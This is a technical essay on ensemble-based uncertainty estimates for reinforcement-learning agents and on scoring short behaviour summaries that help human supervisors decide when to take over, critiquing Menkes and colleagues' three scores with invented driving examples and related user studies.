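Ghasemipour and colleagues compared ensembles of different sizes in tasks where an agent must learn from fixed recordings and avoid actions with uncertain values. In simple locomotion tasks, 64 networks did no better than four, but in the two versions of the largest maze, they raised average scores from 46.8 to 72.6 and from 58.2 to 71.4. Training with 64 networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less computation, but they failed in the mazes with most settings. These scores measure how well an agent acts on the uncertainty estimates, so they are only indirect evidence of how good the estimates are.

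### Shared training targets

Training the networks on a shared target can also erase their disagreement. Suppose a stretch of road always leads to the roadworks, and a car earns no reward on it. The five networks value the roadworks at 4, 7, 6, 9 and 4. If each network computes its target from its own estimate, with γ at 0.9, they learn values of 3.6, 6.3, 5.4, 8.1 and 3.6 for that stretch. The variance is 3.6, so the uncertainty about the roadworks carries over to the stretch, as it should. If they all train on the average estimate instead, every target is 5.4. With enough recordings of the stretch, their disagreement there falls to almost nothing, although the value of the roadworks is as uncertain as before.

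Some well-known methods deliberately share targets across networks. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) describes EnsembleDQN, which averages the networks' estimates in the target to make the values more accurate. Anyone who reuses such an ensemble to measure uncertainty will underestimate that uncertainty. Osband and colleagues instead give each network its own target.

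Ghasemipour and colleagues studied a common variant in which the shared target is pessimistic, set to the mean minus one standard deviation. They showed mathematically that, for idealised wide networks, the resulting penalty for uncertainty can become a bonus. This happened for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 small simulations with linear models. In the maze tasks, agents with shared pessimistic targets failed completely, whether the ensemble had four networks or 64, while agents with separate targets did well, although the two programs differed by just two lines of code.

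### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that random priors interfere with Q-learning even when each network has its own target. If the estimate is f + p, the trainable part f in effect learns from an altered reward:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \gamma\, p(s', a') - p(s, a)$$

Suppose the true reward is 1 and the prior is 2 in the current state and −1 in the next. With γ at 0.9, the altered reward is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) − 2 = −1.9. Because the prior is random, this adds noise to every target, and training spreads the noise from state to state. Their remedy uses three networks. One learns the ordinary value from the real rewards, another learns to cancel the prior in recorded states, and a third propagates what remains of the prior back to earlier states.

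They tested this on recordings of a partly trained agent in the pole-swinging task. The split version was better than ordinary training at giving high uncertainty to states outside the recordings' usual range, and its uncertainty correlated better with the actual errors in value. However, their finished algorithm discards the signs of the uncancelled remainders, because their sizes alone guide an exploring agent better. The earlier version is therefore the better choice for a calibrated variance.

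*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* estimates uncertainty with two networks instead of an ensemble. The first is a fixed random network g, which is used to construct a reward, g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), for which g is the correct value function. The second network learns values from this reward by policy evaluation. It can recover g only where the recordings cover everything the policy would go on to do, so the squared gap between the two networks measures the uncertainty. The paper proves that for infinitely wide networks, this gap matches the variance of an ensemble. In grid tasks where an agent had to reject jobs it couldn't do, the method performed about as well as large ensembles with a fraction of the computation.

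The same paper gives an example of uncertainty that comes from a later step. An agent walks along a chain of states and takes action *a* in each one. A new policy does the same except in the third state, where it takes action *b*. The recordings include action *a* in the first state, but its value under the new policy is uncertain because two steps later the policy takes an action that was never recorded in that state. A method that only checks whether the current state and action are familiar would miss this.

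### Why the score needs other trajectories

An ensemble trained on a summary's clips shows how much those clips would teach a learner of that kind. To score the summary, a program has to test the ensemble on situations outside the clips. A model that memorised five clips would predict those five perfectly even if it could predict nothing else. Testing on the clips would therefore give every summary nearly the same excellent score, including one made of five clips of the same empty road. Menkes and colleagues avoid this by computing their scores on held-out trajectories.

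Each episode has to go entirely into either the training data or the held-out data. Holding out a random 20% of individual steps instead would leave 96% of them with at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, ignoring the ends of episodes. In a driving simulator, that neighbour shows the same cars in almost the same positions. The returns overlap as well, because the return at one step is that step's reward plus γ times the return at the next. A model could score well by recognising the episode, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it predicts returns in new traffic. For the same reason, 50 episodes of 40 steps are closer to 50 independent observations than to 2,000.

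When a search compares many summaries on held-out data, the best score tends to be too high. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate summaries would let a model predict 60% of the agent's actions correctly. On a small held-out set, each measured score might typically be off by about three points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 1,000 will score nearly 70% by luck, then fall back to about 60% on new episodes. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because many candidates share clips and all are scored on the same held-out set, which makes their errors correlated. It still grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the held-out set gets larger.

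Menkes and colleagues use a search that breeds each generation of summaries from those that scored well in the last, and they describe a single held-out set. The scores in their convergence plot improve from one generation to the next, but some of that improvement may come from fitting the held-out episodes. Testing the winning summary once on a third set would show whether it does. With 300 recorded episodes, for example, 200 could supply the clips, 50 could guide the search, and 50 could be kept for the final test.

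Upadhyay's method holds out some of the recordings to rescale its uncertainty estimates, then uses the same recordings to choose how pessimistic the agent should be on each task. Those recordings therefore can't be used to check the scale or the level of pessimism independently.

### Checking predicted uncertainty against returns

Complete held-out episodes record the agent's reward after every step, so a program can compare predicted returns with actual ones. But a single return depends partly on chance. On the wet road where braking returns 0 or 10, a network that correctly predicts the average of 5 still has a squared error of 25 every time. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reduces this noise by running the same policy several times from the same state and averaging the returns. In the wet-road example, averaging 25 runs reduces the variance due to chance from 25 to 1.

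The check then goes like this:

1. Train the ensemble by policy evaluation, so that it predicts what the agent will earn.
2. Pick states from held-out episodes, restart the simulator at each one 25 times, and average the returns.
3. Sort the states into groups by the variance of the ensemble's predictions.
4. In each group, compare the average squared gap between prediction and return with the gap that the variance implies.

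If the true value has the same distribution as another network's prediction, the expected squared gap for M networks is the variance times (1 + 1/M), plus the remaining noise from chance. For five networks, the first term is 1.2 times the variance. The table shows invented results for three groups of states, where chance adds 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0.

| Group of states | Ensemble variance | Expected squared gap | Observed squared gap |
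|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Medium variance | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| High variance | 3.0 | 4.6 | 19.0 |

The ensemble is well calibrated in the first two groups. In the third, after subtracting the noise from chance, the squared error is five times what the variance implies. Diaz-Bone and colleagues report, among other measures, the correlation between uncertainty and error. That correlation would be high here because the error rises with the variance, but it would be just as high if every predicted standard deviation were ten times too small. It may be enough for ranking situations, but not for telling a supervisor how unsure to be.

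A standard deviation of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so Upadhyay divides it by a typical prediction error measured on held-out transitions. If the typical error is 2, the 0.5 becomes 0.25, and if it is 0.2, the 0.5 becomes 2.5. Without this step, the score in one task fell from 59.3 to 16.1, though that comparison used a single training run. The rescaling is the same for every state, and Upadhyay says it gives no guarantee for individual states. It also can't correct cases where the networks agree on a wrong prediction. A variance of 0.005 would have to be multiplied by 7,200 to match a squared error of 36, and applying that factor to every state would make the other estimates useless. *CARE-VI* instead sets a minimum level of uncertainty in advance and checks it on independent held-out data, so that near-perfect agreement never counts as certainty.

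Upadhyay measures the typical error one step at a time, by comparing the estimate for a state with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Estimates can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a network estimates 5.4 for one state and 6 for the next, with no reward in between and γ at 0.9. The estimates pass because 0.9 × 6 is 5.4, but if the second state always leads to a crash after the recording stops, both are far too high. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the harder case where nobody can observe full returns for the policy. It corrects a trained model's predictions using a reference sample of transitions, and proves bounds on the remaining error. A program that has complete episodes of the agent's own driving can use the returns directly.

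Those returns can expose the invented agent's mistake even without an ensemble. At the blocked lane, the squared difference between the agent's estimate and the actual return is 196, large enough to stand out in a list of its worst predictions. This check requires a blocked lane among the held-out episodes and access to the agent's Q-values, which Menkes and colleagues assume they don't have.

### What the agent's usual runs leave out

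A held-out set, like the pool of clips, can miss rare situations. An agent that crashes in 1% of episodes will still get through 300 episodes without a crash about 5% of the time. An ensemble can pass every calibration check on such a set and still be badly wrong about the situations missing from it.

The usual runs also show only the actions the agent chose. At the blocked lane, they can show that keeping lane returns −8, but not that braking would return 5. A supervisor could learn that something goes wrong there without learning whether she could prevent it. With a simulator, a program can restart from the recorded state, force the car to brake and measure the return, which isn't possible with recordings from a real road.

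Conditions may also change after the recordings end. The video-streaming agent in Rotman and colleagues' study did better than the simple rule on network conditions like those in its training data, but usually did worse on different conditions, sometimes by a large margin. Testing the agent on held-out data from the original conditions would not have revealed this.

If the supervisor drives for a mile and then hands back control, she may leave the car at a speed or in a lane that the agent would never have chosen. Recordings of the agent driving alone contain few or no such states, so a test of how the agent copes with them has to start from states that a human driver has produced.

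## Three scores for a candidate summary, and what each one rewards

Menkes and colleagues score each candidate summary as a whole, in three ways. They train one ensemble of Q-networks on the entire pool of recorded trajectories and, for each summary, another ensemble on its clips alone. The first ensemble indicates what a learner of this kind could learn from all the recordings, and the second indicates how much of that it can learn from a few clips. Two of the scores compare these ensembles on a set of held-out trajectories, D̃. The other score uses a program that learns to imitate the agent's actions.

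In the formulas below, Q^agent is the full-pool ensemble and Q̂_j is the ensemble for candidate summary S_j. The first state and first action of held-out trajectory i are s₀ⁱ and a₀ⁱ.

### The variance ratio

$$\text{Score}_1(S_j) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{i \in \tilde{D}} \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat{Q}_j(s_0^i, a_0^i)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(Q^{\text{agent}}(s_0^i, a_0^i)\big)}$$

Var is the variance of the predictions within the summary's ensemble divided by the variance within the full-pool ensemble, averaged over held-out trajectories. A lower score is better. If the summary's networks have a variance of 6 at the start of a trajectory and the full-pool networks have a variance of 2, that trajectory contributes 3 to the average. A contribution of 1 would mean that the predictions of the summary's networks vary no more than those of the full-pool networks.

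Menkes and colleagues introduce this score as the one that reduces uncertainty. They hypothesize that complex situations produce a high variance in the denominator, and that a good summary would include clips of these situations because the clips would lower the variance in the numerator. In their closing discussion, however, they describe all three scores as serving different aspects of policy reconstruction. That description also fits the formula, which measures how close the summary's ensemble comes to the full-pool ensemble.

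### The value gap

$$\text{Score}_2(S_j) = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{i \in \tilde{D}} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{agent}}(s_0^i, a_0^i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_j(s_0^i, a_0^i)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the networks in an ensemble. Again, a lower score is better. Menkes and colleagues added this score to guard against cases where the two ensembles have very different averages.

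Such cases can get an excellent variance ratio. Suppose a summary consists of five clips of smooth driving in which every step earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the networks may all learn to predict 10 everywhere, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The variance of their predictions is then close to zero, even in a state where another car is about to cut in. If the full-pool ensemble predicts 6 there, the squared gap between the two predictions is 16, which reveals the mistake.

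But this works only if the full-pool ensemble is right. Neither ensemble score uses the returns in the held-out recordings. Suppose the full-pool networks share the invented agent's mistake about the blocked left lane and predict 6.0, when the true return is −8. A summary whose networks predict 6.2 has a squared gap of 0.04, while one that shows the failure clearly, so that its networks predict −7, has a squared gap of 169. The value gap would therefore rank the first summary higher, even though it preserves the mistake.

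The value gap also measures how well a learner recovers the values of the agent's actions rather than its choices. It uses only the value of the action the agent took, so a learner can get a perfect score without knowing what the alternatives are worth. To predict that the agent will keep its lane on the open road, for example, a learner would need to know that changing lanes is worth slightly less there.

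### The imitation score

$$\text{Score}_3(S_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log f_j(a_n \mid s_n)$$

The third score measures how well a learner predicts the agent's choices. The program f_j is a classifier trained on the summary to estimate the probability f_j(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The score averages the logarithm of that probability over the N state-action pairs in the held-out trajectories, so it is higher when the classifier gives more probability to the actions the agent took. Menkes and colleagues use XGBoost as the classifier, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

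For a simulator with five driving actions, such as the set the Farama Foundation documents, a program that gives each action a probability of 20% scores −1.61 per step. A program that gives the correct action 80% scores −0.22, and one that gives it 1% scores −4.61.

Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Suppose a classifier gives the correct action 90% probability in almost every state but only 1% in a rare situation that makes up 2% of the steps. Its average log probability is −0.195, and the rare situation accounts for nearly half of the loss. The imitation score can therefore reward a clip of a rare situation more than a plain count of correct predictions would. This doesn't help with the invented agent's blocked lane, though, because the agent keeps its lane there just as it does on the open road. A classifier that has seen only open road will probably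 predict that action correctly.

The logarithm also causes a problem when a summary leaves out an action. If none of the five clips shows braking and the classifier gives braking a probability of zero, a single held-out step with braking makes the score minus infinity. To avoid this, a program must give every action some minimum probability, but Menkes and colleagues don't specify one.

They suggest that imitation may be closer than estimating Q-values to how people interpret a summary. Support from the earlier experiments is mixed, since people mostly imitated in the HIV task but leaned towards inferring goals in the gridworld. Because the choice of user model matters so much, Lage and colleagues suggested involving people in the selection.

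### Only the start of each trajectory

The imitation score uses every step of the held-out trajectories, but the variance ratio and the value gap use only the first step. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an episode in the highway simulator lasts 40 seconds by default, on a four-lane road. If the agent makes one decision per second, the two ensemble scores use only one of the 40 decisions in each episode. The default settings don't fix the starting lane, so the starting states should at least vary by lane.

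The value of the first action includes all later rewards, but discounting shrinks the distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash with a 10-point penalty thirty steps after the start lowers the return by only 0.42. Disagreement between networks shrinks faster, because each step back multiplies the variance by 0.81. If the networks have a variance of 4.5 at some roadworks, only about 0.55 of it reaches a starting state ten steps earlier. A summary that resolves their disagreement about the roadworks would therefore get little credit.

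Scoring every held-out step, or starting the held-out trajectories at random points, would fix this. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) uses a related method to choose training data. It divides the recordings by time step and examines how many state-action pairs to take from each. A program that scores summaries could divide the held-out steps similarly to make sure that late steps count.

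### Searching for the best summary

Menkes and colleagues don't give the size of their pool, but even a modest pool has too many possible summaries to check them all. There are 2,535,650,040 ways to choose five trajectories from 200. If training and testing the networks took one minute per summary, checking them all would take about 4,800 years.

They use a *genetic algorithm* instead, which works like this:

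1. Start with a population of random summaries and score each one.
2. Keep some of those with good scores.
3. Build new summaries by taking trajectories at random from two good ones.
4. Add some entirely new random summaries.
5. Score the new population and repeat.

For example, one good summary might contain clips 3, 17, 42, 88 and 150, and another might contain clips 9, 17, 61, 120 and 199. Combining them could produce a summary with clips 3, 17, 61, 88 and 199. The random additions keep the search from settling too early on a few clips. With 100 summaries and 50 generations, the search would need at most 5,000 evaluations, or about three and a half days at a minute each.

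Menkes and colleagues plot the imitation score over the generations for several summary lengths. The score improves, and they report similar trends for the other two scores. The plot shows that the search finds better summaries than it started with, but not how close they are to the best. They don't report a comparison with random sampling, which would be useful because 5,000 random summaries would have a 99.3% chance of including one from the top 0.1%. Another check would be to shrink the pool to 30 trajectories, which allows only 142,506 summaries. If the classifier trains in a tenth of a second, scoring them all would take about four hours and would show whether the genetic algorithm finds the best summary.

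Chance in the training makes the search harder, because networks with different starting weights will give the same summary different scores. A program that keeps the highest-scoring summaries will tend to favor those that scored well by luck. Retraining the networks for the top summaries with new starting weights would reveal some of these.

A simpler approach is to add one trajectory at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Fewer May Be Better* to shrink the datasets agents learn from. They start with a stricter relative of the value gap, seeking the smallest dataset whose Q-values stay within a fixed distance of the full-data values for *every* state and action, so a rare situation matters as much as a common one.

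Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they approximate it. They calculate how each trajectory would change a network's weights, rather than training new networks for each candidate, and pick the trajectory that best matches the change still missing from the set. They prove that their objective is weakly submodular, which roughly means that a trajectory tends to add less as the set grows. This limits how badly a search that adds one trajectory at a time can do.

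Choosing five clips from 200 by adding one at a time would take 990 evaluations, even with full retraining, but it could miss clips that are useful only together. For example, a clip of the car braking behind a slow vehicle in the middle lane and a clip of it failing to brake in the left lane may each reveal little alone, but together they show that the lane makes the difference.

### Why the variance ratio can favour an open road

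The variance ratio may reward the wrong clips, and a better search would not fix that. Menkes and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but it follows from their formula. The full-pool ensemble is the same for every candidate summary, so the denominators never change during the search. Dividing by them gives each held-out trajectory a fixed weight, which is lowest where the full-pool variance is highest. If complex situations have the highest variance, as Menkes and colleagues expect, they count the least.

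Suppose each held-out trajectory starts in one of the invented driving agent's four situations, in the usual proportions. Let u be the variance of the summary's networks in a situation that the summary doesn't show, and v the variance of the full-pool networks. Suppose also that a clip of a situation brings the variance there down from u to v and has no effect elsewhere. If p is the situation's share of held-out cases, its contribution to the score drops from p × u/v to p, so the score falls by

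$$p\left(\frac{u}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table uses invented variances to compare this fall with two other scores. The fall in the average variance, p(u − v), leaves out the denominator. The plain reduction, u − v, also leaves out how common the situation is.

| Situation | Share | u | v | Fall in variance ratio | Fall in average variance | Plain reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 70% | 2 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
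| Slow car ahead | 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Car cutting in | 8% | 12 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Blocked left lane | 2% | 18 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 9 |

The variance ratio selects the open road and the slow car, and the open road accounts for almost all of the improvement. As shown earlier, this pair of clips is worth nothing to the supervisor, because neither would change her decisions. The plain reduction selects the blocked lane and the car cutting in, the pair worth most to her. The average variance selects the open road and the car cutting in.

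The denominator is only part of the reason the score favours the open road. Removing one unit of variance lowers the ratio by 10 on an open-road trajectory and by 0.11 on a blocked-lane one. The open road is also 35 times as common, so a unit of variance there counts 3,150 times as much overall. Menkes and colleagues criticised reconstruction for using clips on harmless open-road behaviour, and their alternative can do the same.

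These numbers show what is possible under the formula, but they aren't results from the paper's simulator. The paper doesn't report which situations the winning summaries contained under this score.

### When the ratio would work as intended

The calculation assumes that a summary can leave out the open road, but the clips are whole episodes, and most probably include some. The summary's networks would then agree about the open road almost as well as the full-pool networks do. If u there is 0.11 instead of 2, choosing a clip for its open road lowers the score by only 0.07. The slow car and the car cutting in then rank highest, as they did when clips were chosen by importance, and this is the best defence of the ratio.

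The blocked lane still ranks last. To rank above the car cutting in, its variance without a clip would have to exceed 81, nine times its full-pool variance. For the ratio to favour complex situations in general, the proportional gap between u and v has to be enough larger there to make up for their rarity. This can happen if the pool contains many recordings of a complex situation, so that the full-pool networks agree about it and the networks without a clip disagree strongly. But then the denominator is low in that situation, not high as Menkes and colleagues assume.

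The motive for comparing the two ensembles is reasonable, since the networks disagree in some situations even with the full pool, and it seems unfair to penalize a short summary for that. Subtracting the full-pool variance would remove this penalty without changing the weights. It also wouldn't change which summary wins, because every candidate's score would drop by the same amount.

Information theory also supports measuring uncertainty in proportions. If a prediction is normally distributed, reducing its variance from u to v lowers its entropy by ½ ln(u/v). Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, describe a standard criterion that averages this reduction over the cases someone wants to predict. In the invented example, the criterion gives the open road 1.05, the slow car 0.14, the car cutting in 0.04 and the blocked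 lane 0.01. It ranks them in the same order as the variance ratio, but the open road leads by less. Proportional measures suit someone who cares as much about halving a small uncertainty as halving a large one. A supervisor deciding whether to take over cares about points of return, so halving a tiny uncertainty barely helps her.

### Changing the weights

Dropping the denominator leaves a well-established criterion, which is to minimise the average predictive variance. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* names this as one of the two most popular aims in choosing data for a statistical model. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan use it in *Active Learning with Statistical Models* to choose new training examples, estimating the average at reference points drawn from the cases the model will face.

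In the invented example, this average still ranks the open road first because it is so common. If the score ignored how common each situation is, the summary would include the blocked lane, but also any freak event for which the networks' predictions are highly uncertain. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, show a similar problem with a popular criterion that selects examples for their information about a model's parameters, regardless of which cases the model will have to predict. As they enlarged the pool of candidates, the criterion selected more obscure examples and the model's predictions got worse.

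Their own criterion measures information about predictions for a chosen set of target cases. Those cases can come from the same distribution as the pool or from a different one that reflects the task. Hvarfner and colleagues likewise note that experts can specify how much each region should count. For takeover decisions, a designer could therefore multiply the shares by the stakes.

State importance is an obvious measure of the stakes, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses it to select baseline summaries. With the true returns, importance is 0.3 for the open road, 5 for the slow car, 16 for the car cutting in and 13 for the blocked lane. Multiplying each situation's fall in average variance by its importance gives 0.40, 3.00, 10.24 and 2.34, so the open road drops to last place.

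Adding the same weights to the variance ratio doesn't fix it. The results are 3.99 for the open road, 3.00 for the slow car, 2.56 for the car cutting in and 0.26 for the blocked lane. The open road still ranks first because its tiny denominator raises its score more than its low stakes reduce it.

Dividing by v or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, would limit this effect. With a minimum of 1, the unweighted ratio still selects the open road and the slow car. With a minimum of 4, the car cutting in narrowly replaces the slow car (0.16 against 0.15). Once the minimum reaches 9, all four denominators are equal, and the ranking is the same as for the average variance.

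The floor also helps because small ensembles estimate variances poorly. If the true full-pool variance is 0.1, an ensemble of five networks will usually estimate something between 0.012 and 0.28. With a u of 2, the ratio could then range from about 7 to about 165. The program trains the full-pool ensemble only once, so a held-out trajectory on which the five networks agree by chance would have too much weight throughout the search. A floor of 1 would remove most of this excess weight, and using more networks would make chance agreement rarer.

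### Checking against real returns

Changing the weights cannot reveal a mistake that both ensembles share. Cohn and colleagues split a learner's expected squared error into three parts: noise in the outcomes, the squared *bias* (how far the average prediction is from the truth), and the variance of the predictions. They assume the bias is small enough to ignore and minimise the variance. That assumption is risky for networks that learn from five clips. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* similarly warns in its abstract that such criteria depend on the right hypothesis being among those the model considers, and that this may be their main weakness.

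The value gap estimates the bias, but relative to the full-pool ensemble instead of the truth. A simple repair is to replace that ensemble's average with the return Gⁱ that the agent actually earned in held-out trajectory i:

$$\frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{i \in \tilde{D}} \Big(G^i - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_j(s_0^i, a_0^i)\big]\Big)^2$$

Chance makes each return noisy, but it adds the same expected amount to every candidate's score, so on average it doesn't favour any summary.

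How much a clip improves either version depends on what the networks predict without it. Suppose they predict the same number, either 7 or 10, for every situation they haven't seen, and that a clip fully corrects the prediction. Suppose also that the full-pool ensemble matches the agent's own estimates. The table gives each situation's share times the squared error that its clip would remove.

| Situation | Value gap, networks predict 7 | Value gap, networks predict 10 | Real returns, networks predict 7 | Real returns, networks predict 10 |
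|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 6.30 | 0 | 6.30 | 0 |
| Slow car ahead | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Car cutting in | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Blocked left lane | 0.02 | 0.32 | 4.50 | 6.48 |

If the networks predict 10, even the original value gap selects the car cutting in and the blocked lane. But it selects the blocked lane to teach that the return there is 6, which is false. If the networks predict 7, the original value gap ranks the blocked lane last. With real returns, the blocked lane is in the top two whether the networks predict 10 or 7, and the clip teaches that the return there is −8.

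For this comparison to be fair, the networks have to predict the returns the agent will get, not those the best driver would get, so deep Q-learning is the wrong way to train them. When Yang and colleagues select data, they use recorded returns as the training targets, because targets that depend on the network's own estimates keep shifting. Recorded returns would also suit the summary's networks. However, Yang and colleagues select only from recordings with high returns, since they want the new agent to learn from good behaviour. That restriction would not suit a summary, because a supervisor needs to see some of the bad behaviour too.

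Real returns help only if the held-out set contains the failure. Scoring every step would make that more likely, because the program could also use blocked lanes that the car reaches later in an episode.

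## Whether chosen demonstrations help people judge and intervene

Menkes and colleagues tested only one of their three scores on people, the imitation score, which favours summaries that let a program predict the agent's actions. They left the variance ratio, the score meant to reduce uncertainty, for future work. An earlier version of the paper, *Trust me on this*, appeared in 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test of the other scores since. Evidence on whether clips can teach people about outcomes therefore has to come from studies with other methods and questions.

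### The takeover study

Menkes and colleagues built a highway agent with a known fault. A well-trained policy drove the car in three of the four lanes. In the leftmost lane, a crude policy took over that only accelerated or only slowed down, so that was where the agent needed a human.

Each of the study's 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low imitation score, then answered ten questions. Each question showed two driving scenes that paused partway, and the participant chose the one in which they would take over driving from the agent. In five questions, one scene paused just before the agent acted badly, so there was a right answer. The other five were controls with no clear answer, and the analysis excluded them.

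People who had seen a high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the agent needed help in the left lane. The paper doesn't report the statistical test or the group sizes. If the groups were equal in size and people's answers varied about as much as guesses do, a p-value of 0.02 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 questions out of five, such as 58% correct against 50%. The difference would be larger if participants varied more in ability.

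A low-scoring summary is also a weak baseline, because nobody would choose one on purpose. Without the new method, the supervisor in the car would watch random clips, a HIGHLIGHTS summary or nothing. Menkes and colleagues report no comparison with any of these. A group that saw no summary would have been especially useful, since some of the right answers may have been obvious from the paused scenes.

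Random clips might do nearly as well with this agent. A classifier can't learn how the agent drives in the left lane from clips that don't show it, so the low-scoring summaries probably showed little left-lane driving. In that case, the study mostly compared people who had seen the fault with people who hadn't. If one episode in four includes some left-lane driving, five random episodes have a 76% chance of showing it. If half of them do, the chance is 97%.

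If random clips closed half the gap between the low-scoring and high-scoring summaries, then under the same assumptions researchers would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining difference. With 20 scored questions instead of five, they would need about 115 per group.

A summary chosen by a reconstruction criterion would also reveal this fault. Such a summary helps people predict the agent's actions, and the agent acts differently in the left lane, where it probably drives often. To separate helping people predict actions from helping them predict outcomes, an experiment would need a fault like the invented agent's at the blocked lane, where the action looks ordinary but the result is bad.

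### Collisions in a sample of five

In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed participants a summary with the maximum, a median or a low score, then asked them to pick out the summarised agent from others with clearly different policies. If the summary contained collisions, participants tended to match it with scenes that contained collisions, even when the speeds and lane changes didn't fit. Menkes and colleagues give no figures for this effect, but it led them to suggest combining their scores with other rules.

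People can learn a lot about whether an agent is safe from a crash, but a crash helps them identify the agent only if the other agents crash less often. If all the agents crash equally often, speed and lane changes are better clues to which agent it is.

A short summary also can't show how often an agent crashes. The crash rate across five episodes can only be a multiple of 20%. If an agent crashes in 5% of its episodes, 77% of random five-episode summaries will contain no crashes, and the rest will show a crash rate of at least 20%, four times the true rate.

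Suppose a viewer compares this agent with one that crashes in 10% of episodes, and she judges by whether a summary contains a crash. She will choose correctly in 32% of cases, when only the worse agent's summary contains one, and wrongly in 13%, when only the safer agent's does. In the remaining 55%, both summaries or neither will contain a crash, so crashes won't help her decide.

Selecting for dramatic moments could remove even this weak signal. In 300 recorded episodes, the safer agent would crash about 15 times and the other about 30 times. If a method selects crashes, all five clips could show crashes for either agent, and the two would look equally dangerous. Telling viewers how common each situation is, as Amir and Amir advise, would help if people can use such figures.

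### Success rates and failure descriptions

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use these rates for household robots. A *robot foundation model* is a general-purpose model that lets a robot attempt many tasks on request, including tasks that nobody has tested it on. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 tasks from published robot evaluations, such as moving a can of soup to the refrigerator.

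Before each attempt, participants saw a still picture and some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate for the task, its most likely way of failing, its real success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from that similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, which the program picked at random according to the task's real success rate.

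All four kinds of information made people feel better informed. Only the estimated success rate improved their predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. But the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would have been more accurate. Predicting success on the 12 tasks with success rates above 50%, and failure on the other four, would have been right about 76% of the time.

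The scoring may explain part of the shortfall. Sheidlower and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed, rather than asking them to predict the outcome. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer as a prediction of failure. A participant who saw a success rate of 60% and answered "neutral" was therefore counted as predicting failure.

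The "estimates" were also the real results for each task, relabelled as the robot's own forecast. The study therefore shows what people do with an accurate forecast, which a real robot may not be able to give.

Descriptions of failures didn't improve people's predictions or make them more comfortable with the robot. Even so, 63% of participants found the estimated failures useful, and 71% found the real failures from similar tasks useful. The descriptions may help with something the study didn't measure, such as preparing for a failure. A person who knows that a robot tends to drop a vase can stand ready to catch it, even if she can't predict whether the robot will drop it this time. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes drop them, and one worried about damage to a ceramic tile floor. Knowing how an agent fails could matter as much to a supervisor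 as knowing how often it fails, because it tells her what to watch for.

### Conditions the agent hasn't met

A success rate describes the conditions under which someone measured it. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to prepare viewers for different conditions by taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar and filming what it did there. Their method works like this:

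1. Run the agent and pause it at a random point.
2. Let a second policy, the explorer, steer for a fixed number of steps towards places the agent doesn't usually go.
3. Give control back to the agent and record the rest of the run.

The explorer uses only ordinary moves, so the agent never starts from an impossible state. If the explorer were a simulated human driver, a program could also record how the agent copes when the supervisor hands back control.

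Frost and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with four connected rooms, using an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one room. Participants saw ten videos of the agent. One group saw random videos. Another saw videos containing the states with the lowest entropy, following the critical-states approach. The third saw videos that started where the explorer had taken the agent. The grid was simple enough for the researchers to write the explorer by hand and have it cover all the reachable states evenly.

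In the first task, the agent started in a room where it usually failed, and participants had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. In groups of ten, participants were right 4% of the time after seeing random videos, 15% after seeing critical states, and 36% after seeing the explorer's videos. The last group did significantly better than the others, but they would have been right 33% of the time by guessing.

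So the new videos helped mainly by not misleading people. The other two groups had never seen the agent in the test room, and they probably often chose a wrong answer that showed the agent always succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. On this task, people who watched the agent's usual behaviour did worse than if they had just guessed.

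In the other task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting points. The three groups, of 17 to 21 people each, were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time. These differences were not significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, answering "fail" every time would have scored about 75%, which is better than all three groups did, including the people who had seen the agent all over the grid.

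### Showing what another action would have led to

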